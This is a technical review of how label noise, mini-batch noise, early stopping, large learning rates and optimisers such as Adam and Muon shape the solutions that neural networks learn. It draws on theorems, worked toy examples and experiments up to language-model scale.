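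The theorems about neurons dying cover only completely random labels, and the results for moderate noise are experimental. In simulations with completely random labels, neurons with biases stopped firing because the biases became strongly negative, while in networks without biases all the weights shrank towards zero.

### Noise in the labels or noise in the weights

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, compared label noise with Gaussian noise added to every weight update. They wanted to explain why neurons in the brain gradually change what they respond to even when an animal's surroundings stay the same. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on several tasks, including predicting what an animal would see next as it moved along a corridor.

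They measured two kinds of sparsity. The *active fraction* is the share of all unit–input pairs in which the unit is active. The fraction of *active units* is the share of units that are active for at least one input. A network can have a low active fraction even when every unit is active for some input.

| Measure, over 362 simulations | Label noise | Noise in the weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Active fraction | Fell clearly | Fell clearly |
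| Fraction of active units | Fell much less | Fell clearly |
| Sum of the Hessian eigenvalues (trace) | Fell slowly | No systematic fall |
| Fraction of non-zero eigenvalues | Not the quantity this noise targets | Fell |

The loss settled within 100,000 steps, while the runs lasted ten million. Noiseless gradient descent showed no change after the loss had settled.

These results match the earlier drift rules. Label noise lowers the sum of the curvatures, while Gaussian noise in the weights lowers the sum of their logarithms and so pushes hardest on the smallest curvatures. A unit that is inactive on every input contributes only zeros to the Hessian, so driving small curvatures to zero can mean deactivating whole units.

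The variance ranged from 0.1 to 1 for label noise and from 0.01 to 0.1 for update noise, so the simulations are better evidence about which quantities change than about how fast they change. In separate runs with update noise, stronger noise made units go silent sooner but left the final sparsity about the same.

Ratzon and colleagues also analysed four sets of recordings from the hippocampus of mice and rats. As the animals became familiar with a place, fewer cells were active and the remaining ones carried more information about position. This resembles the simulations, but it doesn't identify the kind of noise or learning rule in the brain.

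### A finite number of neuron directions

The most general recent result for ReLU networks is for a different training procedure. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose width goes to infinity, trained with weight decay and Gaussian noise added to the weights. The analysis follows training to its long-term distribution, then takes the Gaussian noise to zero. In that limit, the incoming weights and biases of all the neurons lie along at most 2P − 1 directions. ReLU neurons with the same direction act as one neuron, so an infinitely wide network has the *effective width* of a finite one.

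P is the number of ways a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can split the training inputs into two groups, counting the case where all are on one side. Three points in a plane that are not on one line have four such splits. One keeps all three together, and the other three each separate one point from the rest. This gives at most seven directions.

The bound comes from grouping neurons by the inputs that activate them. Each of the P splits allows two groups, because either side can be active, so there are 2P groups. Within a group, a neuron's output on the training data is linear in its incoming weights and bias. The loss favours one direction, and weight decay penalises everything else. The group that responds to no training input has no useful direction, which leaves 2P − 1 directions. Liang and colleagues also prove that any two of the remaining directions activate different sets of training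 inputs or place different inputs exactly on the boundary.

For M inputs in d dimensions, P is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients (M−1 choose i) for i from 0 to d.

| Inputs M | Dimensions d | Largest possible 2P − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 17 |
| 9 | 2 | 73 |
| 100 | 10 | About 35 trillion |

The bound can be weak. In the last row, it is finite but far larger than any practical hidden layer. It also grows with the number of examples, and Liang and colleagues say it is not enough to guarantee good predictions on new data.

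The theorem's proof needs positive weight decay and uses Gaussian noise, rather than label noise, mainly to ensure that training has a unique long-term distribution. In the simulations, more Gaussian noise made the learned function smoother and blurred its kinks instead of sharpening the collapse. Earlier work on the smallest-norm perfect fits had reached a bound of 2P without analysing training, which suggests that the finite structure comes largely from penalising the weights. The new theorem connects such a structure to a training procedure, but it relies on the unproved assumption that the weight distribution converges in a suitable sense as the noise fades.

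The main simulation used 1,000 neurons and nine points in a plane, with weight decay but no Gaussian noise. The neurons with non-negligible weights formed clusters, each less than about 0.05 degrees wide. The initial weights were also very small, which can align neurons by itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of mini-batch noise.

### Different meanings of "simple"

These results measure different things, and a network can be simple by one measure without being simple by another.

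| Source | What becomes small | What can remain complicated |
|---|---|---|
| Gatmiry and colleagues, 2023 | Sum of the product matrix's singular values | The exact rank |
| Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024 | Differences between neurons on the training inputs | The labels, and the neurons' responses to new inputs |
| Blanc and colleagues | Changes between upward and downward bending | The number of kinks |
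| Cornacchia and colleagues | Neurons active for a typical input | The number of different neurons |
| Ratzon and colleagues, label noise | Active unit–input pairs and the Hessian trace | The number of units in use |
| Liang and colleagues | Different neuron directions | The number of directions, which can grow with the data |

Low rank and sparse activity do not imply each other, so counting active neurons cannot confirm a theorem about rank. If 100 identical ReLU neurons respond to half of the training inputs, their feature matrix has rank one and their effective width is one, but their active fraction is 50 per cent, the same as in a typical random network. If 100 neurons each respond to a different one of 100 inputs, their active fraction is only 1 per cent, but their feature matrix has rank 100.

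## What does early stopping do, and how does it differ from noise?

*Early stopping* ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when the error on held-out data stops falling. The weights stop before they reach the set of minimisers, whereas the slow drift moves them along that set. In the two-weight network, stopping gradient flow early leaves the product w₁w₂ short of 1, so the network computes a different function than it would at a minimum. The drift changes the sizes of the two weights but not their product.

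### A penalty that fades

Linear regression from zero has an exact formula for the effect of stopping. Take one principal direction of the Hessian, with curvature m. The remaining error in this direction shrinks at rate m, so after a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) the coefficient has reached the fraction

1 − e^(−mt)

of its final value. This makes early stopping a *spectral filter*, which lets through the directions of high curvature and holds back those of low curvature. *Ridge regression* does something similar by adding λ times the squared length of the coefficients to the average squared error, which gives the fraction m/(m + λ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods with λ set to 1/t.

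| mt | Fraction with early stopping | Fraction with ridge penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.91 |

Early stopping helps because label errors do the most damage where the curvature m is low. The variance they cause in a fully fitted coefficient is proportional to 1/m. If two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, stopping at t = 10 fits the first almost completely and the second to 9.5 per cent. The variance in the second direction is then 0.9 per cent of what it would be after full training, but the model also misses about 90 per cent of any true coefficient there.

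When the ridge penalty λ is set to 1/t, where t is the stopping time, early stopping fits between 1 and 1.2985 times as large a fraction of the true coefficients as ridge does. Its bias is therefore no larger than ridge's, and its variance, which grows with the square of that fraction, is at most 1.69 times as large. Ali and colleagues used this to prove that early stopping's expected squared error in the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any true coefficients and any stopping time. If the true coefficients favour no direction and both methods are tuned optimally, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, it was 1.0036.

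Two later results are compatible, though they seem to favour different methods. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, proved that early stopping never quite matches the best ridge penalty, except in trivial cases. They assume that the true coefficients are spread evenly over all directions, for which ridge is the ideal method. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that early stopping is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, while even the best ridge penalty can be worse than early stopping by a power of the number of examples. When the signal lies mostly in directions of high curvature, ridge shrinks coefficients that early stopping leaves almost intact, by 9 per cent in the last row of the table.

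Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping to SGD that uses each example once, with a decreasing learning rate. Each method has lower error than the other on some problems, by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples, so the two are not interchangeable even in linear regression.

Ali and colleagues show that the coefficients reached by stopping at time t exactly minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, whose strength in a direction of curvature m is m/(e^(mt) − 1). This strength falls to zero as t grows, whereas the strength of the label-noise penalty, ησ²/B, stays fixed for as long as the noise continues. Longer training therefore weakens the effect of early stopping, but it strengthens the effect of label noise by giving the drift more time. Stark and Steinberger found the same contrast with an explicit penalty. Once they added the best ridge penalty to the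 loss, the error fell steadily throughout training, so stopping early only increased it.

Early stopping also acts on different directions from noise. It matters most where the curvature is small but positive, whereas noise makes the weights drift along the set of minimisers, where the curvature is zero. Early stopping can therefore regularise linear regression, where noise causes no drift.

### Stopping between two features

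In matrix factorisation from small weights, the network learns large singular values first, so the stopping time determines the rank. Suppose the target has singular values 2 and 0.5, and both of the network's singular values start at 0.0001. By the equation given earlier for balanced layers, they reach half their final values at about t = 5 and t = 17. At t = 10 they are 2.000 and 0.014, so the network is nearly rank one. One continuous measure of rank, the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, is 1.007 then and 1.25 after full training.

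How precisely we must time the stop depends on the starting size. Suppose we want the first singular value to be within 0.05 of its target while the second is still below 0.05.

| Starting size | First is close enough from | Second is small enough until | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 3.4 | None |
| 0.0001 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11.4 | 31.1 | 19.7 |

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, calculated such windows for symmetric matrices. Within each window, the network is close to the best rank-*r* approximation of the target for some *r*. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) had already shown that early stopping gives solutions of low effective rank in networks with more than two layers when the target is symmetric.

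*Algorithmic Regularization in Model-free Overparametrized Asymmetric Matrix Factorization* (Jiang, Chen and Ding, 2022) proved a similar result for rectangular matrices, random starting weights and steps of finite size. To reach an error of ε, the weights must start at a size of roughly ε^(1/δ), ignoring constants, where δ is the gap between neighbouring singular values as a fraction of the larger one. For a gap of 10 per cent and an error of 0.01, that size is around 10⁻²⁰, so early stopping cannot separate features of similar strength in practice.

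In their simulation, the target was a 250 × 200 matrix of rank 5 plus a fixed matrix of small random errors, and the network had enough weights to fit both. When gradient descent started from small weights, it came close to the best achievable error on the rank-5 part, then got worse as it fitted the random errors, so stopping early would have kept the better result. It never came close to that error when it started from moderate weights.

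Fresh label noise would not remove those random errors at small learning rates. The stored target contains them, so the average label does too, and every minimiser reproduces them. The drift can remove redundant directions from the hidden layer, but the product of the layers stays near the stored target, except in features weak enough for the noise to suppress.

### What SGD changes between saddle points

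Mini-batch noise could in principle upset this schedule, but in the deep linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues it changed only the speed of learning, not the order. Their formula for the noise along each feature helps to explain why. For a network with L balanced, aligned layers and a feature with target strength s and current strength w, the variance is proportional to

(2(s − w)² + σ²) × w^(4(L−1)/L),

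where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Without label noise, this is close to zero before the network starts to learn the feature and again once it has finished. It peaks when w is half of s in a two-layer network and 60 per cent of s in a four-layer one. The peaks in a four-layer experiment agreed with the prediction.

In this model, mini-batch noise hardly disturbs a network that has learned one feature but not yet the next, because the learned features have no remaining error and the next one is still too weak to fluctuate. The low-rank window therefore still exists with noise, but its timing changes. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the features, while a simulation of the continuous-time model took about 30. A stopping time calculated from that model would have been much too early.

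### Right labels before wrong ones

Early stopping is best known for protecting a network from label errors that stay the same throughout training. A small linear model shows why it can work. Suppose a data set contains ten photographs of dogs that should all be labeled +1, but two are mislabeled −1. All ten photographs share one feature with value 1, and each also has a private feature, with value 0.32, that no other photograph has.

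The curvature is then 1.01 for changes in the average output and 0.01 for differences between the outputs. Gradient flow from zero fits the average label, 0.6, by about t = 5. At that point the output is positive for all ten photographs, including the two with wrong labels. Those two outputs turn negative only at about t = 47.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a version of this in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, for a network with one hidden layer whose inputs form tight clusters. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the network comes to label every input near a cluster centre correctly, even if up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The number of steps this takes does not grow with the number of examples. To fit the wrong labels, the network's weights must move much further from where they started.

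They also trained a network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 handwritten digits, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. After 200 epochs the network had fitted almost all the random labels, and its test accuracy had dropped. When they stopped training early, the network predicted the true label for nearly all the training images, even with half of the labels corrupted.

The proof keeps the weights near their starting point, as in the lazy regime. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), by Han, Huang and colleagues, extends the result to a network that learns features. Each input contains a patch that indicates the true class and a patch of random noise. In the first stage of training, the network classifies every training example by its true class, whatever its label. In the second stage, it uses the random patches to memorise some of the wrong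 labels, and the test error rises to at least half the smaller of the two label-flip probabilities. The error rises partly because the test inputs reuse random patches from the training set.

Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained with full batches on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels first. A three-layer network trained on handwritten digits showed a similar order. The proposed explanation is that each wrongly labelled example can produce a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. Stopping such a run early would leave a network that has fitted the wrong labels but learned only part of the pattern.

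### When memorising errors does no harm

Even if a model fits the wrong labels last, fitting them doesn't necessarily make its predictions on new data worse. In the model of the ten photographs, a new photograph of a dog has the shared feature but none of the private ones. The model's output for this photograph is about 0.59 at t = 5 and stays there while the model memorises the two wrong labels.

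Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars with fixed random labels, then tested them on new cats and dogs. In small or shallow networks, the test error eventually rose as the networks memorised the cars. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every car, and early stopping brought no visible benefit. The result held when they put the random labels on cats and dogs instead, and when they used data augmentation and a falling learning rate.

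They then derived the exact boundary for a model with fixed features, in which a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The features have a shared part, which can represent the rule, and a private part, which can only memorise. Early stopping helps if the shared part's strength divided by the private part's exceeds

1/(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The threshold is 1.06 when 10 per cent of the labels are random and 0.19 when half are, regardless of the number of examples. Below it, the test error falls until the model has fitted every label. At the threshold, the fully trained model has a lower test error than any other model in the family at any stopping time. Above it, stopping early helps, but the gain was only a few tenths of a percentage point for one set of features that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped in detail. The theory shows that complete memorisation can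 be the best choice but, as they acknowledge, it does not establish that deep networks learn features with this balance.

### Why fresh noise is different

Now suppose we give all ten photographs the correct label and flip each label with probability 0.2 at every step. The average label is again 0.6, but now for each photograph separately. The private features have no lasting difference between photographs to fit, so their weights only fluctuate. Fixed errors change which functions minimise the training loss, and early stopping is a way to avoid reaching those functions. This reason for stopping doesn't apply when the errors are redrawn at every step, because there is nothing to memorise.

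With fresh label noise, training longer can be better than stopping early. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses inputs whose useful signal is weak compared with their random part. At first, the network's use of the signal and its memorisation of the random parts both grow exponentially, and by the end of this stage memorisation dominates the output. After that, the label noise keeps memorisation within a fixed range, while the network's use of the signal keeps growing until it dominates. Stopping after the first stage would leave the network at the point where memorisation most outweighs the signal.

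### Two clocks

The slow drift creates a similar conflict because it needs far more steps than fitting does. In the two-weight network at η = 0.01, drift takes on the order of 10,000 steps and fitting on the order of 100. A run that reaches (2, ½) and stops 200 steps later removes only 2 per cent of the imbalance, lowering the sharpness from 4.25 to 4.18. At η = 0.001, stopping at the corresponding point removes only 0.2 per cent.

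Stopping rules that wait for the validation error to improve can fail in the same way. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 256, a rule that waits ten epochs stops training after fewer than 2,000 steps without improvement, about a hundredth as many steps as in Damian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. Stopping when the loss levels off may also leave a wide linear network in the lazy regime, because the escape time that Zhang and colleagues derived also grows as 1/η². They got their gains on CIFAR-10 by training for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, where the drift is a hundred times as fast as at 0.01.

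The choice is hardest when the stored labels contain errors and the practitioner also adds fresh noise. Symmetric fresh noise doesn't change a wrong label's average, so the network can still memorise the error. In the model of the ten photographs, the network memorises the two wrong labels after about 4,700 steps at η = 0.01, while the drift in the two-weight network takes 10,000 steps. Stronger fresh noise would help, because it speeds up the drift in proportion to σ² but doesn't speed up memorisation. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 would cut the 10,000 steps to 2,500, but the weights would jitter more widely around the minimisers. These numbers come from two separate toy models, so in a real network the drift could finish first.

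## Does the effect survive larger learning rates, other optimisers and large models?

The slow-drift result applies to SGD with a small learning rate, run long after the network has fitted its data. Practitioners usually choose larger learning rates, and they train language models with optimisers that rescale the gradient, on text the model mostly sees once. Each of these choices can change which solution training reaches.

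### A ceiling on curvature

Gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, during full-batch training. It tended to rise as long as training was stable. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 to stay stable at that peak.

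At ordinary learning rates, the largest curvature reaches the limit of 2/η. In a small tanh network with η = 0.01, it climbed to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, more widely at each step, and the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the largest curvature hovered at or just above 200 while the loss fell unevenly. Cohen and colleagues named this regime, which occurs even without noise, the *edge of stability*.

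The argument behind the slow drift also suggests why training recovers. Any movement across a valley pushes the weights toward lower curvature, and here the movement comes from the oscillation instead of random jitter. The oscillation dies out once the curvature is below 2/η.

For the two-weight network with η = 0.5, the stability limit on sharpness is 4. The minimiser at (2, ½) has sharpness 4.25, so it is unstable. After a small nudge, the residual r changes sign and grows by about 12 per cent at every step. Each step also removes a fraction η²r² of the imbalance. The sharpness falls to about 3.8, according to a small-oscillation estimate, and stays there. Label noise would keep lowering it toward 2.

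The ceiling also limits only the largest curvature. Thousands of other eigenvalues can sit just below it, so the trace can remain high. The ceiling also rises as the learning rate falls. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 0.01 to 0.0067, the largest curvature immediately began to rise toward the new limit of 300. A lower learning rate makes the gradual drift slower but does not reverse it.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) measures the curvature of each mini-batch's own loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Under mini-batch SGD, this average rises to about 2/η and levels off there, whatever the batch size. The largest curvature of the full loss does not level off at any fixed value, but it is then below 2/η, and lower still for smaller batches. Small batches can therefore favour flat solutions even on data that the network can fit exactly, where the slow drift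 would stop.

Momentum lowers the ceiling for small batches and raises it for large ones. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the same quantity settles at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. The first value matches the stability limit given earlier for plain SGD at the equivalent learning rate, and the second matches the limit for gradient descent with momentum.

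### Do large steps make networks sparser?

Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues argued in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) that large learning rates lead SGD to learn sparse features. According to Corlouer and colleagues' summary, a large learning rate makes the loss level off early, and the gradient and noise then together push non-linear networks toward sparser solutions. The rules for diagonal networks suggest a reason. Mini-batch noise shrinks the effective starting weights only while residuals remain, and steps too large for the loss to settle keep the residuals from vanishing.

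Large steps can also have the opposite effect. In a diagonal network, each step multiplies a coefficient's imbalance by 1 − z², where z is the learning rate times the slope of the loss with respect to that coefficient. The coefficients that the target needs often have the largest slopes, so their effective starting weights shrink most. A smaller effective starting weight means a larger penalty in the final solution, so large steps can most heavily penalise the coefficients that a sparse solution would use.

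Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, isolate a second effect that can offset this one. They call it the Drift, but "directional bias" is clearer here because the effect is unrelated to the slow drift along the minimisers. It adds ½Dⱼβⱼ to the quantity that the final coefficients minimise, where each step adds log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z to Dⱼ. If a coefficient has to grow from zero to a positive value, its slope is negative, so for moderate steps Dⱼ becomes negative and the added term lowers the minimised quantity when βⱼ is positive.

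| Size of z | Shrinkage from one step, −log(1 − z²) | Directional bias from one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 1.14 |

For small z, the shrinkage is about z² and the directional bias about ⅔z³, so theories that assume small steps can leave out the bias. The bias has the same sign as z, so it accumulates while the slope keeps one sign. At the edge of stability, the slope alternates in sign and successive contributions to the bias nearly cancel, but the shrinkage keeps accumulating.

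Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with three coefficients that must satisfy two equations, √2β₁ + β₃ = 3.1 and √2β₂ + β₃ = 3.1. The sparse fit is (0, 0, 3.1) and the dense fit is about (2.2, 2.2, 0). Full-batch gradient descent ended closer to the sparse fit at a learning rate of 0.3. At 0.4 it oscillated and put more weight on the first two coefficients.

Stability alone accounts for much of this difference. The table gives the lowest curvature that each fit allows.

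| | Sparse fit | Dense fit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Trace | 6.2 | 8.8 |

The ceiling is 6.7 at η = 0.3 and 5 at η = 0.4, so the sparse fit is unstable at η = 0.4 no matter how training reaches it. But the sparse fit is the flatter of the two when flatness is measured by the trace. Label noise at a small learning rate would therefore move the weights toward the solution that the edge of stability rules out at η = 0.4.

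Noise may explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues saw a benefit. According to Sanyal and colleagues, SGD spreads the shrinkage more evenly over the coefficients than full-batch descent does, so the effect is more like starting all of them at smaller values. But in their larger test, with 48 examples and 768 coefficients, four of them non-zero, both methods missed the sparse target at η = 0.35. They came much closer with a modified update that shrinks the large-slope coefficients least.

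### Adam lowers a different kind of sharpness

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another, vⱼ, of its squared gradient. It divides the first average by √vⱼ before taking a step, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. The decay rates of the two averages are β₁ and β₂.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* extends the limiting equation for SGD to this optimiser. Let t be the number of steps times η², and let S be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√vⱼ. With label noise, the weights θ move along the set of minimisers according to

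dθ/dt = −(σ²/4B) P S × sum over j of (1/√vⱼ)∇Hⱼⱼ,

dvⱼ/dt = c(σ²Hⱼⱼ/B − vⱼ),

where Hⱼⱼ is the curvature along weight j, P removes any motion that leaves the set, and c = (1 − β₂)/η². (The paper prints ½ instead of ¼ and an additional factor of S. The version here agrees with the SGD equation when S is the identity, and both versions have the same resting points.)

Once vⱼ has settled at σ²Hⱼⱼ/B, each term in the sum is proportional to ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ, which is twice the gradient of √Hⱼⱼ. Adam therefore comes to rest where

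√H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + …

is stationary along the set, while SGD does so where H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … is stationary. Suppose one minimiser has curvatures 1 and 1 along its two weights, and another has 2.25 and 0. The trace is 2 at the first and 2.25 at the second, so SGD favours the first. The sums of square roots are 2 and 1.5, so Adam favours the second. Adam's measure also depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas rotating the weights leaves the trace unchanged.

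The strength of the label noise cancels out of Adam's drift, because stronger noise also raises vⱼ. Near (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the equation implies that Adam shrinks the imbalance by a factor of e about every 2/η² steps. SGD takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps to do the same. For η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, that is 20,000 steps for Adam and a million for SGD.

In a diagonal network with inputs of equal scale, Adam's measure becomes the sum of √|wⱼ|, which favours zeros more strongly than the L1 norm does. The paper tested this on 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them non-zero. As the number of examples grew, Adam's test loss dropped abruptly to near zero at about 420, while SGD's fell more gradually.

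The square root may not fully explain Adam's abrupt recovery. The researchers also tried variants that divide by vⱼ^λ, which should minimise the sum of |wⱼ|^(1−λ). Even a small positive λ gave the same abrupt recovery, although the predicted penalty is then almost the L1 norm. The square-root penalty can trap training in a local minimum. For the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, Adam's measure is proportional to 1.41 at (2, 0), 2 at (0, 1) and 2.41 halfway between them. Both sparse fits are local minima, so Adam could stay at (0, 1), whereas SGD with label noise would leave it.

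In matrix factorisation with two and with five layers, Adam had a higher test loss than SGD at similar training error. It sharply lowered the sum of square roots but left the trace high. A low trace favours low rank in this problem, but Adam's measure concerns only individual weights, and a low-rank matrix need not have any small entries.

The theorem assumes that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η² and that there is no weight decay, so it does not cover AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models.

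Ordinary mini-batch noise affects Adam even before the slow drift begins. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, analyse runs of about 1/η steps. Adam's averages include gradients from earlier weights, and with large batches this memory biases training toward sharper regions. Raising β₂ with β₁ fixed strengthens this effect when batches are large but counteracts it when they are small.

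The reversal should occur near the batch size at which gradient noise is about as large as the gradient itself. The usual default, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, therefore suits small batches, while large batches work better with β₁ and β₂ close together. Cattaneo and Shigida report that these predictions held in small language-model experiments with overfitting and in one larger single-pass run.

### Muon needs noise to learn strong features first

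The optimiser Muon, mentioned earlier for learning features in parallel, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and replaces all its non-zero singular values with 1, an operation called the *matrix sign*. In the two-layer model of matrix factorisation, Jacobs and Burkholz show that each singular value θ with target λ then follows

dθ/dt = √θ × sign(λ − θ).

The square root of θ grows at the same constant speed for every feature, so the weak features reach their final values first because they have less far to grow.

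Mini-batch noise changes this by blurring the sign. Take a single number whose sign decides the step. Without noise, signals of 0.1 and 0.2 both give a step of 1. After adding normal noise with standard deviation 1, the average steps are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the step is again proportional to the signal. Applied to Muon, this argument gives

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

when the noise is strong, after rescaling time. The next table compares how long features take to reach half their targets from a start of 10⁻⁶. The unit of time differs between columns, so only the order and the ratios within a column matter.

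| Target λ | Gradient flow | Full-batch Muon | Muon with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Noise restores the order of gradient flow but not its long gaps. In simulations with one example per batch, the gaps were more pronounced than the model predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that real mini-batch noise has a low-rank structure that their model leaves out. Greater depth also widens the gaps.

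For diagonal networks, where the matrix sign becomes the sign of each entry, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the solution that the noisy version reaches. With tiny starting weights and L layers, this solution minimises the sum of |wⱼ|^(1+1/L). The exponent is 1.5 for two layers, which doesn't produce exact zeros, but it approaches 1 as depth grows. In a test with 20 layers, 40 examples and 100 coefficients, full-batch sign descent fitted the data with a dense solution, while small batches recovered the five non-zero coefficients. Gaussian noise worked too, but they added it to the gradient of the coefficients, not to each weight separately.

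Noise can also change which linear classifier training finds. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) studies a family of methods that includes sign descent and Muon. It constructs a data set on which training on one example at a time without momentum leads to a fundamentally different solution from training on full batches. Momentum brings the small-batch solution close to the full-batch one.

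Jacobs and Burkholz then looked for simpler weights in transformers. They measured *effective rank*, the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's normalised singular values, which equals r for a matrix with r equal non-zero singular values. In a small image transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective rank at every learning rate tested. For the product of the query and key matrices, which is used to compute attention scores, effective rank rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batch to the largest.

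The language-model result is much smaller. It comes from a Llama-type model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of web text, and is measured by the sum of the effective ranks of the model's linear layers. The learning rate stayed fixed in one set of runs and rose in proportion to the batch size in the other.

| Batch size | Total effective rank, fixed rate | Accuracy, fixed rate | Total effective rank, scaled rate | Accuracy, scaled rate |
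|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 42,928 | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 40.48% | 42,952 | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 40.18% | 43,048 | 40.78% |

Quadrupling the batch size raised the total rank by 0.6 per cent at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3 per cent at a scaled one. These differences are slight but real, since the gaps between the smallest and largest batches far exceed the variation between seeds. With scaling, accuracy hardly changed despite the higher rank.

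Noise may not have caused even this small difference. Every run used the same number of tokens, so the largest batch allowed about 6,100 updates and the smallest about 24,400. Random starting matrices have high effective rank, and fewer updates leave the weights closer to their starting values. Raising the learning rate, which partly makes up for the missing updates, removed about half of the difference in rank.

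### When the model sees each example once

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once, so the training loss estimates the loss on new data, and the model cannot memorise an example through repetition. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether SGD noise still matters in this setting. They trained a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic CIFAR-style images, the image network ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet, and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-small on web text. The ImageNet runs only approximated a single pass, using ten epochs with altered images.

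They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps, so larger batches saw more data. When the networks trained on a smaller data set many times, the low-noise runs improved faster at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than the noisy ones. In single-pass training, less noise gave a lower loss throughout.

That result could still mean that noisy training leads towards a different, worse solution. To check, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 and switched to 512 after 2,880 of about 4,800 steps. After the switch, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted in time. The model's predicted probabilities also moved closer to those of a low-noise model at the same loss, differing by about as much as those of two low-noise models with different random starts.

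Vyas and colleagues conclude that SGD noise in single-pass training affects the speed of progress and the scatter around the path, but not which function the network learns. They explicitly make no such claim about the weights, partly because networks with reordered or dead neurons can compute the same function. The slow drift changes the weights while leaving the training outputs almost fixed, so their experiments do not rule it out. Single-pass training does not make their outcome inevitable, since they found that weight decay could still improve results there.

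Later language-model work has mostly examined how noise affects optimisation. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that plain SGD can compete with Adam at GPT-2 scale with small batches and carefully tuned momentum and gradient clipping. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) still treats the single-pass result as the relevant one for language models.

### What bears on frontier-scale training

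The closest evidence on frontier models comes from the GPT-2 and Llama experiments, which combine transformers, natural text and modern optimisers. They suggest that batch noise has little effect on the learned function and a slight effect on rank. But the models tested are orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and neither experiment measured curvature. The edge of stability could matter in frontier models because it depends on large steps rather than long training near a minimum. However, *Edge of Stochastic Stability* lists very large models and Adam among the cases it leaves largely unexplored.

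The label-noise theorems and the CIFAR-10 experiments are weak evidence about pretraining. They describe networks that have reached a set of minimisers and stay there, whereas developers normally stop pretraining while the loss is still falling. Unpredictable text is a lasting source of noise, but the noise is stronger for some tokens than for others, which could favour sharper solutions. The theorems are more relevant to fine-tuning, where developers often train on a small data set for several epochs.

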